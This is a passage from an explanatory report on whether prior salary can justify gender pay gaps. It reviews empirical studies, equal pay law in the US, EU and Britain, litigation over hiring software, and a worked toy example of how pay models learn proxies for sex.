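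That 38% is not a measure of discrimination, because it also includes the effect of anything else the survey did not record, such as willingness to work long hours at short notice. The explained part may also include discrimination, since an employer that keeps women out of better-paid occupations produces a gap that is counted as due to occupation. Blau and Kahn (2016, working paper version) judged that psychological traits explain a small to moderate part of the gap, and that experiments strongly suggest discrimination plays some role.

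Altonji, Humphries and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Trends in the Gender Gap for Highly Educated Workers*, found that the unexplained part shrank between the 1931 and 1950 birth cohorts, stayed level for people born from 1951 to the late 1970s, and then began to shrink again. Many senior employees today belong to the generations for which it stayed level.

Figures for single occupations are more recent but cruder. *The Numbers Don't Add Up*, a fact sheet from the Institute for Women's Policy Research (IWPR, 2026), reports that women working full time in 2025 had median weekly earnings of $1,089, compared with $1,326 for men, or 82.1 cents on the dollar. Women earned at least 5% less than men in over four-fifths of occupations, and among retail sales workers they earned 70.6 cents on the dollar. The comparisons within occupations don't control for experience, employer or the particular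 job. For example, a salesperson in a car showroom and one in a clothes shop may both count as retail sales workers.

### What recruiters do with a disclosed salary

An experiment can avoid these problems by making the applicants equivalent and assigning their salaries. For *Salary History and Employer Demand* (2023), Agan, Cowgill and Gee hired 256 professional recruiters at their usual hourly rate to screen applications for a software engineering job. The recruiters did not know that the firm and the applicants were fictitious. Each assessed four men and four women, for a total of 2,048 assessments. The researchers randomly varied whether the form asked for current salary, whether the applicant disclosed one, and how high it was. They set women's salaries at 85% of men's at the same firm and location, but women's disclosed salaries averaged 92% of men's because the men and women came from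 different mixes of firms.

Disclosing pay widened the gap between men's and women's offers. Recruiters offered an average of $97,983 to men who did not disclose and $95,058 to women who did not, a difference of about $2,900. Among candidates who disclosed, the average offer was $109,107 for men and $98,879 for women, a difference of about $10,200.

On average, each extra dollar of disclosed salary raised the offer by 68 cents. The researchers had built each salary from separate amounts for the applicant's firm, sex and standing among colleagues, so they could estimate the effect of each. A dollar that came from being well paid within the firm raised the offer by 73 cents, while a dollar from the premium for men raised it by 48 cents. The recruiters saw only the total, so they had apparently guessed that men's salaries were inflated, but they only partly corrected for it.

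This gives an estimate of *w*. At 0.48, the $5,000 gap in the invented example would fall to $2,400 after one move and about $550 after three, which is close to the mixed rule. In the abstract of the published version, Agan, Cowgill and Gee (2025) report that an extra dollar raised offers similarly for men and women. If the average figure of 0.68 applied to the male premium too, about $1,570 would remain after three moves. Either way, recruiters carried forward much less of the gap than the 5% rule does. But the applicants were all software engineers a few years out of college, and the recruiters knew that the firm paid between $70,000 and $120,000 for the job, which probably pulled their offers together. An employer with no pay range might rely more heavily on prior pay.

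Recruiters also drew conclusions when applicants didn't disclose a salary. They offered applicants who disclosed about 7.5% more than those who didn't, and treated the silent ones roughly as if their pay were at the 25th percentile among their colleagues. Disclosing raised a man's offer by about $10,800 but a woman's by $3,900, partly because recruiters held silence against women less. The researchers explain this by saying that women at every salary level are less comfortable disclosing, so recruiters can infer less about a woman's pay from her silence.

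### Ability or outside options

An employer might use prior pay for reasons unconnected with sex. A high salary may be evidence of ability that a résumé doesn't show. It may also indicate what other employers would pay the candidate, which the firm has to beat to hire them.

Agan and colleagues measured both beliefs. They asked recruiters for the highest salary the firm should accept for each applicant, to measure how valuable they thought the applicant was, and for the offer the applicant would have an even chance of accepting, to measure what they thought competitors would pay. An extra dollar of salary raised the first figure by 65 cents and the second by 77 cents. An extra dollar of the male premium raised them by 42 cents and 62 cents. So recruiters took men's extra pay more as a sign of what it would cost to hire them than as a sign of ability. Among applicants who disclosed more than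 $70,000, each additional $10,000 reduced the chance that the recruiter would recommend them by about 4 percentage points.

*On the Basis of Leverage*, a paper presented at a conference in August 2026, supports this reading with data on more than 700,000 initial salary offers from 2017 to 2020 and interviews with two dozen hiring managers and pay specialists. It describes employers as basing offers on the candidate's perceived bargaining power, not directly on perceived quality.

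This evidence supports employers who describe prior pay as a recruiting tool, but it doesn't show that the tool is free of discrimination. Suppose most firms in a town pay men $55,000 and women $50,000 for the same work. A man who refuses $50,000 can earn more elsewhere, so a firm that matches his salary is responding to a real cost. But his outside option is better than a woman's because the other firms discriminate. Outside options are therefore one way discrimination can pass from one employer to the next.

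The ability reading is harder to assess because the experiment measured recruiters' beliefs about fictitious candidates, so it cannot show whether men with higher salaries would have done the job better. If they would have, employers who lost access to prior pay should have made worse hires. Laws that ban employers from asking about prior pay make it possible to check this.

### What happened when states banned the question

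From 2017, a number of US states barred employers from asking applicants about prior pay. Simply comparing these states with the rest would be misleading, because a state that passes such a law may already be doing more about equal pay. Researchers have tried several ways to deal with this problem.

Hansen and McNichols (2020), in *Information and the Persistence of the Gender Wage Gap*, studied California, whose salary history ban took effect in January 2018. They built a "synthetic California", an average of states without bans, weighted so that its ratio of women's to men's earnings tracked California's from 2006 to 2017. Over the next two years, California's ratio rose by 0.0099, or about one cent on the dollar, relative to the synthetic one. To judge whether that could be chance, they repeated the calculation for each state without a ban, as if it had passed one. Nearly half showed a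 departure at least as large, relative to how well the method had fitted them before (p = 0.45). For all the ban states together, the rise was 0.0151 (p = 0.50).

Some groups showed larger effects. The ratio rose by 0.023 among workers over 35 (p = 0.075) and by 0.047 among married people whose children were all over five (p = 0.025). Women in these groups are the most likely to have taken a pay cut after having children, so the pattern makes sense. But the researchers tested about ten groups, so one low p-value is not surprising. Among people over 35 who had just started a new job, they estimated a rise of 0.20, enough to close the whole gap. That is hard to believe, and because only about 2% of workers start a job in a typical month, the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero (p = 0.15).

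A ban should mainly affect people who change jobs, so Bessen, Denk and Meng (2024), in *Perpetuating wage inequality*, focused on them. They used the same monthly government survey, from 2013 to early 2020, with about 52,000 earnings records of people who had changed employers in the previous three months. To compare similar places with and without a ban, they used counties in the same local labour market on opposite sides of a state border. They also subtracted any change in pay among workers who stayed in their jobs, assuming it reflected something other than the ban, such as wider concern about equal pay.

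After a ban, job changers earned 4.0% more on this measure, and women who changed jobs earned 6.2% more (7.8% before adjusting for people who stayed). Women changing jobs had been earning 14.3% less than men changing jobs with similar education, experience, occupation and industry. Bessen and colleagues divided 6.2 by 14.3 and concluded that bans removed 43% of that gap. This is probably too high, because men gained as well. By the same calculation, men who changed jobs earned about 2.1% more, so the gap narrowed by about 4.1 points, or 29%.

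Bans that applied only to public employers had no significant effect on women in private firms, which suggests that a general change of attitude did not produce the gains. The researchers also found no rise in staff turnover or fall in output per worker, either of which would be expected if employers had lost useful information about ability. But few workers change jobs in any one year, so a loss might not show up in output per worker across a whole state. The bans also raised the share of job advertisements that listed a salary by about 3 percentage points from 9.3%, and some of the gain may have come from applicants knowing more.

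Other researchers have found smaller or opposite effects. The Kenan Institute (2021), summarizing work by Ouimet and her co-authors, reported no significant change in the gap among new hires overall. The gap narrowed modestly in male-dominated occupations and those with large gaps, where pay fell for both sexes but less for women. Tunc (2025), who used differences in when states introduced bans, found that they lengthened unemployment by about 19%, made full-time work 4.8 percentage points less likely, and lowered women's wages enough to widen the gap. Women drove the changes in employment. Longer searches would make sense if prior pay helps employers and applicants find suitable matches. A study of people who have already found jobs, like the one by Bessen and colleagues, could easily miss these longer searches.

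*On the Basis of Leverage* points the other way again. In its 700,000 offers, removing information about past pay reduced the differences between men's and women's offers. Offers are closer than a state's average earnings to the decision courts care about, since an employer would use prior pay when making an offer.

Researchers may disagree partly because they counted different workers. Bessen and colleagues criticised several earlier studies for mixing people who changed jobs with the far larger number who did not, which dilutes any effect, and for including private workers in states that restricted only public employers. A ban on asking also does not remove prior pay from hiring, because applicants can volunteer it. Agan, Cowgill and Gee (2024), in *The Gender Disclosure Gap*, surveyed US workers in 2019 and 2021 and found that 28% always volunteered their salary, 52% gave it only if asked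 and 19% never did. Men volunteered it more often than women, even at similar pay. Volunteering rose by 6 to 8 percentage points in about 18 months. If employers come to treat silence as a sign of low pay, as the recruiters did, a ban's early effects may fade.

### Do the studies compare people in the same job?

The *Boyer* dissenters made a fair objection that the panel's figure of 84 cents on the dollar does not compare people in the same job. The same objection applies to the newer figure of 82.1 cents and to Hansen and McNichols, who compared average earnings across whole states. Decompositions and the study by Bessen and colleagues meet it in part by adjusting for occupation and industry, but two people in the same occupation and industry may still do different work for different firms.

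The objection is weaker than it looks because the Act requires equal work only in the new job. Two pharmacists at one hospital may have come from a chain store and a research laboratory, and their prior pay reflects whatever made those jobs pay differently. If discrimination steered women into worse-paid work, prior pay can also carry the effect of that steering forward. Pay gaps between occupations are therefore relevant to prior pay, although a court would still have to decide how much of a gap to attribute to discrimination.

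The Federal Circuit panel had also relied on evidence that women's pay rose and the gap narrowed where bans took effect. The government had cited this evidence when it changed its own hiring rules. It is more relevant than the 84-cent figure because it concerns what happens when employers stop using prior pay. But studies of the bans disagree more than the panel acknowledged, and a narrower gap would show only that prior pay had favoured men, without showing why.

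The recruiter experiment is the only one of these studies that fully meets the dissenters' objection, because every applicant was competing for the same vacancy and the researchers randomized who disclosed and how much. It shows that employers who know about an unjustified difference in pay between men and women will pass on a large part of it. It cannot show how often such differences occur, because the researchers created this one. Measuring that would require earlier employers' pay records for men and women now doing the same job, the same kind of records the hospital in *Boyer* would have to find for a single pharmacist.

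## What do other laws require before a pay factor counts as neutral?

There is rarely evidence of whether discrimination lowered a particular earlier salary, so an Equal Pay Act case can depend on which side has the burden of proof. That burden matters less under some other laws, because they restrict a factor based on its source or its effect on women as a group.

Suppose a company's model, which has no information about anyone's sex, recommends $79,000 for a man and $71,000 for a woman who will do the same job, and the company pays those salaries. Of the $8,000 gap, $3,000 comes from the man's two extra years of experience and $5,000 from his higher prior pay. Under federal law in the Seventh Circuit, the company would probably win unless the woman had evidence that discrimination shaped the earlier salaries. In the Ninth Circuit it would lose, because prior pay is no defence there and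 experience explains only $3,000 of the gap.

### California and New York: where a factor came from

Both states tightened their equal pay laws in 2015. California Labor Code section 1197.5, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, keeps the federal exceptions for seniority, merit and output but narrows the fourth to "a bona fide factor other than sex, such as education, training, or experience". The employer must prove that the factor is not based on or derived from a "sex-based differential ...". The factor must also be "job related" to the position in dispute and meet a business necessity, which California defines as "an overriding legitimate business purpose" that the factor effectively serves. The defense fails if the worker shows that another practice would serve the same purpose without the pay gap.

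New York Labor Law section 194, published by the New York State Senate as *Differential in rate of pay because of protected class status prohibited*, sets nearly the same conditions but covers race, age, disability and other traits as well as sex. Its definition of business necessity is looser, requiring only that the factor have "a manifest relationship to the employment in question".

California adds two rules that would decide the invented case. The factors must "account for the entire wage differential", and "prior salary shall not justify any disparity in compensation". The company can explain only $3,000 of the $8,000 gap. Read literally, the statute then gives it no defence, so it might owe the woman the full $8,000 a year and an equal amount in damages. California does let an employer base a decision on a current employee's existing salary, but only if one of the permitted factors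 justifies any resulting gap. Stericycle won in the Seventh Circuit on the seven men it had transferred at their old salaries, but in California it would have needed a further reason for the difference in pay.

The condition on a factor's origin is the hardest of these to apply to a model. A model learns from past salaries how much each input is worth. Suppose this company used to pay men more, and men also tended to stay longer. Some of the $1,500 that the model adds for each year of experience may then be the old premium for men. The company would argue that the factor is experience, which nobody derived from a pay gap, and the woman would reply that the amount the model adds for it came from one. The statutes leave open whether "factor" includes the weight an employer gives it, and whether a "sex-based differential" means any gap between men and women or only a discriminatory one. Seyfarth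 reported in the 2025 edition of its equal pay survey that courts were still working out California's additional requirements and that helpful decisions were rare.

### The first ruling on New York's test

Anita Eisenhauer, the Culinary Institute of America professor who lost her federal claim, won under New York law on the same facts. The Second Circuit had revived her state claim because New York requires a pay factor to be job-related and the federal Act, in its view, does not. Akpan and McCombs explained this difference to employers in *Second Circuit Holds EPA "Factor Other Than Sex" Affirmative Defense*. In *Eisenhauer v Culinary Inst. of Am* (Acker, 2025), a New York trial court then ruled for her without a trial. By 2020–21 she earned $114,880 and her male colleague earned $121,918, although she had been a full professor for four years longer.

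The institute's defence resembles one that a company could make for a pay model. When the institute hired the two professors, in 2002 and 2008, it rated them on experience and on a cooking and teaching demonstration, and based their starting salaries on those ratings. A union agreement fixed every later raise by formula. The institute argued that it could not have discriminated because it had exercised no discretion after hiring them. Acker replied that New York's law, like the federal Act, imposes strict liability.

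The ruling requires an employer to show that it assessed the factor for the position in dispute and actually considered it when setting the disputed salary. Eisenhauer's claim concerned her pay as a full professor, so ratings from her first job as a lecturing instructor did not count. Acker borrowed an analogy from a 2012 Seventh Circuit case. An admission test helps decide who enters law school, but students' exams then determine their grades. Likewise, an employer should not keep relying on a prediction when it has years of actual work to judge.

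Acker also rejected starting salary as a justification in itself, because a salary from an earlier position is by definition unrelated to the present one. The opinion rules out the middle position of the Eleventh and Federal Circuits too. If prior pay stands in for some legitimate factor, the employer must prove that factor "directly—not by proxy".

A company could meet part of this test more easily with a model than by relying on a hiring official's memory. It can rerun the model without the man's extra experience and show that the recommended pay falls by $3,000. But the same check would show that $5,000 came from prior pay.

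Acker's test for business necessity is the most demanding part of the decision and the most vulnerable on appeal. Drawing on federal cases from the 1970s, the court required the factor to be essential to the safety or efficiency of the business, important enough to justify the pay gap, and better than any alternative that would avoid the gap. That is much stricter than a "manifest relationship". The test also makes the employer rule out alternatives, although section 194 separately provides for the *employee* to show that one exists. A trial court's reading does not bind other judges, and an appeals court could keep the rule on prior pay while relaxing this test.

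### Title VII: what a factor does to a group

To bring a disparate impact claim under Title VII, a worker must identify a specific practice and show, usually with statistics, that it disadvantages her group. The employer must then prove that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt a less discriminatory alternative that would serve the same purpose. Congress wrote this procedure into Title VII in 1991, after a 1989 Supreme Court decision had weakened it, and New York borrowed the language for its own law. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025), a guide to California employment law, notes that California's equal pay law requires neither discriminatory intent nor a specific practice with a discriminatory impact.

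A worker may find it hard to name the practice she is challenging when a model combines dozens of inputs. Under the 1991 law, if she can show that the parts of a decision process cannot be separated for analysis, she may challenge the whole process as one practice.

Models make it easier to search for alternatives. Suppose the company retrains its model without prior pay, and the average gap between men and women in the same job falls from 6% to 2%. If the new recommendations serve the company's purpose equally well, the woman has found her alternative. If that purpose is to pay for skill, the company could check whether the new salaries track performance reviews as closely as the old ones did. If it is to get candidates to accept offers, dropping prior pay may lead some to decline.

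The Bennett Amendment probably stops the woman from bringing a disparate impact claim in a circuit that accepts prior pay as a factor other than sex. The amendment covers only sex, so a Black employee could still challenge the same model for its effect on Black employees' pay.

Workers can no longer count on federal agencies for help in such cases. On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed an order directing the EEOC and the Justice Department to eliminate the use of disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reported. The EEOC then moved to close its pending disparate impact charges, months before the Justice Department issued its opinion against the EEOC's guidelines. An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so the 1991 provisions still apply in court. In practice, enforcement now depends on workers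 who sue for themselves and on states with similar laws.

### *Mobley v. Workday* and the companies that sell models

The most prominent private suit over hiring software is against a vendor, Workday. Derek Mobley sued the company in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated against him and other job applicants by race, age and disability. Workday argued that its customers made the decisions. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed part of the complaint but let the rest proceed.

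Judge Rita Lin rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency but accepted that it could be liable as its customers' agent. She did so because the complaint plausibly alleged that customers had handed Workday their "traditional function of rejecting candidates or advancing them to the interview stage", as quoted by the law firm Proskauer. According to Seyfarth, Lin did not accept Workday's description of its software as a tool that carried out each employer's criteria, and she left open whether Workday might also be an indirect employer.

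In May 2025 Judge Lin allowed Mobley to notify other applicants over 40 so they could join his age claim. The law firm Fisher Phillips stressed that the ruling rested largely on disparate impact. Workday argued in January 2026 that federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants bring disparate impact claims, and cited two appeals courts that had agreed, as HR Dive reported. Lin ruled against Workday, and in July she refused to let the company appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

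A June 2026 ruling went further on vendors' liability. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that under California's anti-discrimination law, a company that carries out regulated activities for an employer is liable for its own conduct, and that liability does not derive from the employer's. Lin also allowed one plaintiff to allege that hiring tools infer illness from signs such as a gap for medical leave, and so screen out applicants by proxy.

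None of these rulings found that Workday's software discriminated. Lin was deciding whether the claims could go ahead, mostly on the assumption that the allegations were true. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the company's two filings of November 10, which ask Lin to refuse class status for the main claims and to break up the age group, now more than 15,000 people. Workday says there is no evidence that its software scored most of them. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained does not include it. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

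Missing data would also be a problem in a pay case, because a worker needs to know employees' sex to measure a model's effect. Employers usually have that information, but a vendor may not.

The case is about hiring, and no court has applied its reasoning to a vendor whose model recommends pay. The argument would extend easily to pay, since employers traditionally set salaries just as they traditionally reject applicants. The argument would be weaker if managers often changed the recommendations.

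### Europe: objective reasons and transparent criteria

European Union law calls the equivalent theory indirect discrimination. An apparently neutral criterion is unlawful if it puts one sex at a particular disadvantage, unless the employer can show that it serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. In *Danfoss* (1989), a Danish firm gave individual pay supplements in a way no employee could follow. The EU's Court of Justice held that when a pay system totally lacks transparency and women earn less on average across a fairly large group, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate. A company that cannot explain its model's recommendations would be in much the same position.

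*Enderby* (1993) compared speech therapists, almost all of them women, with better-paid pharmacists in Britain's health service. The employer said it had to pay pharmacists more because they were scarce. The Court accepted that a shortage could justify a pay difference, but only the part of the gap that it explained. In the invented case, experience alone would bring the man to $74,000. If he would have accepted $76,000, recruitment explains $2,000 of the $5,000 that the model added for his prior pay. American courts that accept a recruiting reason seldom measure how much of the gap it explains, although the Seventh Circuit's reasoning in *Lane* could lead them to do so.

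The 2023 Pay Transparency Directive adds duties that apply before anyone sues. Employers must base pay structures on objective, gender-neutral criteria, including skills, effort, responsibility and working conditions. They must make the criteria they use to set pay easily accessible to workers, and they may not ask applicants about their pay history. An employer that reports a gap of 5% or more in any category of workers, and neither justifies nor corrects it within six months, must review its pay jointly with the workers' representatives. An employer that has failed in its transparency duties bears the burden of proof in court.

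Member states had until June 7, 2026 to put the directive into national law. Poland's recruitment rules, including a ban on asking about past pay, took effect in December 2025. The Dutch government announced well before the deadline that it would miss it and was aiming for January 2027.

The duty to disclose criteria is the difficult one for a company with a pay model. A list of inputs such as experience, qualifications and job grade would look neutral, but workers could not tell from it that the model counts one year in a male-dominated department as much as three years elsewhere. A court may well decide that those weights are part of the criteria the company must disclose.

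### The British material factor defence

Britain is no longer bound by EU directives. Its Equality Act 2010 considers both the employer's reason for a pay difference and the factor's effect on women. Once a woman shows that a man earns more for equal work, the employer must prove that a "material factor", meaning a genuine and significant reason, explains the difference. The defence fails if the factor involves treating her less favourably because of her sex. If the factor is neutral in form but puts women doing equal work at a particular disadvantage, the employer must show that it is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. British lawyers call the factor "tainted by sex" in both cases, but the employer can justify only the second kind of taint. An untainted factor needs no justification, even if it is a poor reason for the difference.

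*Rainey v Greater Glasgow Health Board* (1987) is a prior pay case. The board was setting up its own service to fit artificial limbs and wanted experienced staff from private contractors. Those staff would not accept the lower health service scale, so the board matched their existing pay. Mrs Rainey, whom the board hired directly, earned much less than a man who had transferred. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, accepted the difference because the board could not otherwise have started the service in reasonable time. The board would have had no defence under *Rizo*.

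A need to recruit does not always excuse lower pay for women. In *Ratcliffe v North Yorkshire County Council* (1995), a council had rated the work of its school dinner staff, almost all women, as equal in value to that of some of its male manual workers. It then cut the women's pay to underbid a private contractor. The House of Lords ruled for the women. Like Corning, the council had a commercial reason, but it was taking advantage of the low wages that women would accept.

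For the company with the pay model, much would depend on why it used prior pay. Matching the man's old salary to fill a post urgently might be justified, as in *Rainey*. Adding $5,000 because a model found that prior pay predicts salaries would be harder to defend, since reproducing past salaries is not an obvious business aim. The woman would not need to explain why the model disadvantaged women. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), a discrimination case about a promotion test, the UK Supreme Court held that claimants need not show why a criterion disadvantages their group.

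In the 1980s, an employee of a London medical school wrote software to select applicants as the school's human selectors had done (Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2022, *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law*). To match their decisions, he gave negative weights to women and to applicants who were not white. The Commission for Racial Equality found that the school had discriminated illegally, although the program only repeated what the selectors were already doing. Because he wrote those weights openly, the case was easier than one in which a model learns to produce a similar result from inputs that don't include sex or race.

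### Salary-history bans and inferred pay

Roughly twenty US states restrict employers' use of applicants' past pay, though some of these rules cover only state agencies. Michigan and Wisconsin instead bar their cities from passing bans. A 2024 regulation from the federal personnel office prohibits federal agencies from considering salaries from outside government, but a later administration can replace it without Congress. The government withdrew a companion proposal for federal contractors in January 2025.

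Salary history bans differ between states. New York forbids employers to ask applicants about past salaries or to make employees disclose them as a condition of promotion. It also forbids employers to rely on past salaries to set pay, unless an applicant discloses them voluntarily. Acker relied on this ban as further evidence that prior pay cannot justify a gap. California forbids employers to seek salary history themselves or through an agent, but lets them consider a figure that an applicant volunteers without prompting. An employer there may therefore use a volunteered salary to make an offer and still be unable to cite it in defence of a pay gap.

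A model can closely estimate a salary that nobody disclosed. If an applicant worked as a nurse at a public hospital with a published pay scale, her job title and years of service may be enough to work out her old salary to within a few hundred dollars. A model trained on past salaries could make a similar estimate for most applicants from their last employer, title and city.

No court has ruled on whether such an estimate breaches a ban. The employer's best argument is that it asked nothing and used only the applicant's résumé, which every employer reads. An estimate of what a job usually pays also differs from knowledge of what the applicant earned. But several bans forbid relying on salary history as well as asking for it, and a precise estimate serves the same purpose as the applicant's answer would. New York City's ban already covers employers that search public records for an applicant's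 past pay. A California employer would more clearly breach that state's ban if a vendor bought payroll data and supplied it to the employer's model, because the employer would be seeking salary history through an agent.

The intermediate cases would depend on what the model computes. An employer might never have asked it to estimate prior pay, and its data would have no column labeled prior pay. A worker would have to show that some quantity inside the model closely tracks old salaries and that the recommendation depends on that quantity.

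## How does a model that never sees sex come to use a proxy for it?

A company can delete the sex column from its pay records, train a model on the rest, and still get lower pay recommendations for women than for equally skilled men. The toy pay model, an invented example small enough to check by hand, shows how this happens.

### The toy pay model

A company has the same number of men and women in one job and wants a model to set their pay. Skill, written S, is either 0 or 1, and half of each sex has the higher value. Earlier employers paid the women $5,000 less than equally skilled men, and the company itself has paid them $4,000 less. W is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and all amounts are in thousands of dollars:

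Prior pay: P = 50 + 10S − 5W + a random amount

Past pay in this job: 60 + 10S − 4W

The random amount covers everything else that affects a salary, such as luck or the town. It averages zero and has a standard deviation of 2.5, so about two-thirds of people earn within $2,500 of the average for their sex and skill.

The developers delete W and fit a linear model, a formula that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. A program picks the weights that bring the formula closest to past pay, which it measures by squaring each error and taking the average. With enough employees, it arrives at:

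Recommended pay = 39 + 6S + 0.4P

| Group | Average prior pay | Past pay in this job | Average recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, lower skill | 50 | 60 | 59 |
| Women, lower skill | 45 | 56 | 57 |
| Men, higher skill | 60 | 70 | 69 |
| Women, higher skill | 55 | 66 | 67 |

At each skill level, the model recommends $2,000 less for women on average. That is half the gap in the company's past pay.

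### Why prior pay gets any weight

Only skill and sex affected what this company paid in the past, but the program gives weight to prior pay because doing so reduces the errors. Without prior pay, the best formula would be 58 + 10S, which is $2,000 too high for every woman and $2,000 too low for every man. Its average squared error is 4. The data no longer includes sex, but women tend to have lower prior pay. A formula that recommends less for people with low prior pay therefore comes closer to what the company paid.

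The weight is only 0.4 because prior pay also contains the random amount, which has nothing to do with pay in this job. A weight of 0.8 would reproduce the whole $4,000 gap but add so much randomness that the average squared error would be 4 again. At 0.4 the error is 2, the lowest a linear formula can reach with these inputs.

The usual calculation for a regression weight gives the same answer. Among people of equal skill, prior pay and past pay vary together only because of sex, and their covariance is 5 × 4 × ¼ = 5, where ¼ is the variance of a yes-or-no variable that splits people evenly. The variance of prior pay is 5² × ¼ + 2.5² = 12.5, so the weight on prior pay is 5 ÷ 12.5 = 0.4. Skill adds 10 to prior pay, so 0.4P accounts for 4 of the 10 that skill adds to pay in this job, and the weight on S is 6.

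Sex accounts for half the variance in prior pay among equally skilled people (6.25 of 12.5), and the model reproduces the same share of the company's gap. The more accurately an input predicts sex, the larger this share is. If the random amount had a standard deviation of 1, the share would be 86% and women would get about $3,450 less. If the standard deviation were 5, the share would be 20% and the gap $800.

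The formula treats everyone with the same skill and prior pay alike. A lower-skilled man who earned $45,000 in his last job gets $57,000, and so does a lower-skilled woman who earned the same. The company could accurately call this a uniform rule, as Fresno County could with its 5% raise. But 88% of lower-skilled people who earned $45,000 are women.

If the company had always paid 60 + 10S, prior pay would get no weight, however closely prior pay tracked sex, because there would be no gap in past pay for it to help predict. So in this version of the model, the proxy depends on the company's own discrimination as well as that of earlier employers.

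### What happens when the developers put sex back

If the developers restore W, the program recovers the company's actual rule, 60 + 10S − 4W, with no error. The weight on prior pay falls to zero because prior pay was useful only as a clue to sex, which the data now include.

*Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (Fagan, 2025) gives a lending example of the same thing. A bank is not allowed to refuse loans because of marital status, but its model uses changes of last name and the number of joint bank accounts. Each explains half the variation in defaults. When a statistician adds marital status, it explains all the variation and the other two explain none. Formal tests for proxies build on this comparison.

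The restored formula is worse as a pay rule because it openly pays women $4,000 less. But the developers can now see the deduction and remove it. They can fit the formula with W in the data and then set W to 0 for everyone, which pays women the men's rate. Deleting the column before fitting makes that correction impossible and hides part of the gap in the weight on prior pay. Legal scholars disagree about whether such a correction is lawful. Fagan cites some who argue that certain ways of correcting a model are not discrimination, and another who warns that using race in a model may count as intentional discrimination.

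### When prior pay also reflects skill that nobody measured

Employers do not record every skill. Suppose half of each sex also has a talent for calming angry customers, which is not in the data. This talent raised prior pay by $5,000 and past pay in this job by $4,000. Without sex in the data, the program now gives prior pay a weight of 0.53, and women get about $2,700 less than men who match them on both skills. With sex in the data, the weight falls only to 0.4, and the formula subtracts a further $2,000 for women.

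Three-quarters of the original weight therefore reflects the unrecorded skill, and the rest reflects sex. Even the part that reflects skill carries discrimination forward. If the developers kept the weight of 0.4 and removed the deduction for women, women would still get $2,000 less, because earlier employers paid them $5,000 less for the same talents. McKeown saw evidence of achievement in past pay and Christen saw inherited discrimination, and both would be right here.

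Leaving sex out of the data can even create a pay gap that the company never had. Suppose the company has always rewarded both skills and deducted nothing for sex. Without sex in the data, the model gives prior pay a weight of 0.27, because prior pay helps it estimate the unrecorded skill. Women's prior pay understates that skill, so the model recommends about $1,300 less for them than for equally skilled men. With sex in the data, the weight is 0.4 and the model adds $2,000 for women, which exactly offsets the effect of their lower prior pay.

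All these figures assume that women have the second skill as often as men. Pay data cannot confirm that, because nobody recorded the skill. If fewer women had it, their lower prior pay would partly reflect a real difference in skill. Deciding between these explanations requires assumptions about what caused the lower pay, and a causal analysis has to state them.

### Many weak inputs can act together

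If only skill matters, the toy company could solve its problem by also deleting prior pay. The remaining formula, 58 + 10S, pays equally skilled men and women the same. But a real personnel file has many more entries, and most of them carry a little information about sex.

Suppose the file holds 25 yes-or-no facts, such as whether someone has worked part time or played a team sport. Each is true of 60% of one sex and 40% of the other, and they are otherwise unrelated. Guessing a person's sex from one such fact would be right 60% of the time, and a linear model with only that fact and skill would reproduce about $160 of the $4,000 gap. With all 25, guessing by the majority of the facts would be right 85% of the time, and the model would reproduce about $2,040, slightly more than it did with prior pay. With 101 facts, the guess would be right 98% of the time, and the model would reproduce about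 $3,230. Real facts overlap, so each would add less, but a résumé may contain hundreds of them.

In the toy model, prior pay is a simple proxy because it reveals the trait by itself, while the 25 facts are a complex proxy because they reveal it only together. An employer that checks inputs one at a time would easily identify prior pay as a proxy but might see nothing wrong with any of the 25 facts.

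Inputs can reveal sex together even when none of them carries any information about it alone. Suppose a firm has 40 people in sales and 40 in support, and half of each team is senior. The senior salespeople and the junior support staff are all men, and everyone else is a woman. Women make up half of each team and half of each grade, so neither team nor grade alone helps predict a person's sex, but the two together determine it. A linear formula that adds one amount for team and another for grade cannot use this pattern. A model that computes intermediate quantities can use it, because one of those quantities can be high for senior salespeople and junior support staff and low for everyone else. That quantity would match sex exactly, though it would not be labeled as sex.

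### Why no one has to intend it

At the toy company, the developers removed sex, chose two sensible inputs and trained the model for accuracy. Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst described the general problem in a 2016 law review article, *Big Data's Disparate Impact*. A program that learns from past decisions can reproduce the prejudice of whoever made them, often without anyone intending it.

Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz went further in a 2020 article on proxy discrimination. They argued that a model without access to a protected trait will tend to find proxies for it whenever the trait helps to predict the outcome and no other available data capture the same information more directly. This is why better data on skill would not fix the first version of the toy model, where sex helps to predict past pay only because the company discriminated. In the version where the company paid fairly,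 a record of the second skill would remove the gap.

A model can copy the behaviour of people who don't work for the company that uses it. Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius describe 2013 research showing that Google searches for names common among African Americans brought up more advertisements suggesting an arrest record. They think Google's system probably learned this from which advertisements people clicked.

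Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius also warn that a company could deliberately use a proxy to hide discrimination, which they call masking. In their invented example, 90% of the people who drive a certain model of car, live in a certain postal area and were born between 1981 and 1987 have dark skin. A model could have the same weights whether the proxy was deliberate or accidental, so nobody could tell which it was from the model alone.

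Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool is the best-known accidental case. Geiger, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2024) call it a classic example of gender bias in earlier, smaller language models in *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern*. Reuters reported in October 2018 that Amazon's engineers had trained the tool on résumés the company had received over ten years, mostly from men. The tool marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club", and those of graduates of two women's colleges. The engineers corrected for those terms but could not be sure that the tool would not sort people by sex in some other way, and Amazon eventually disbanded the team. The company said its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates. Deleting one word from a résumé is like deleting one of the 25 facts, because the others can still supply most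 of the information.
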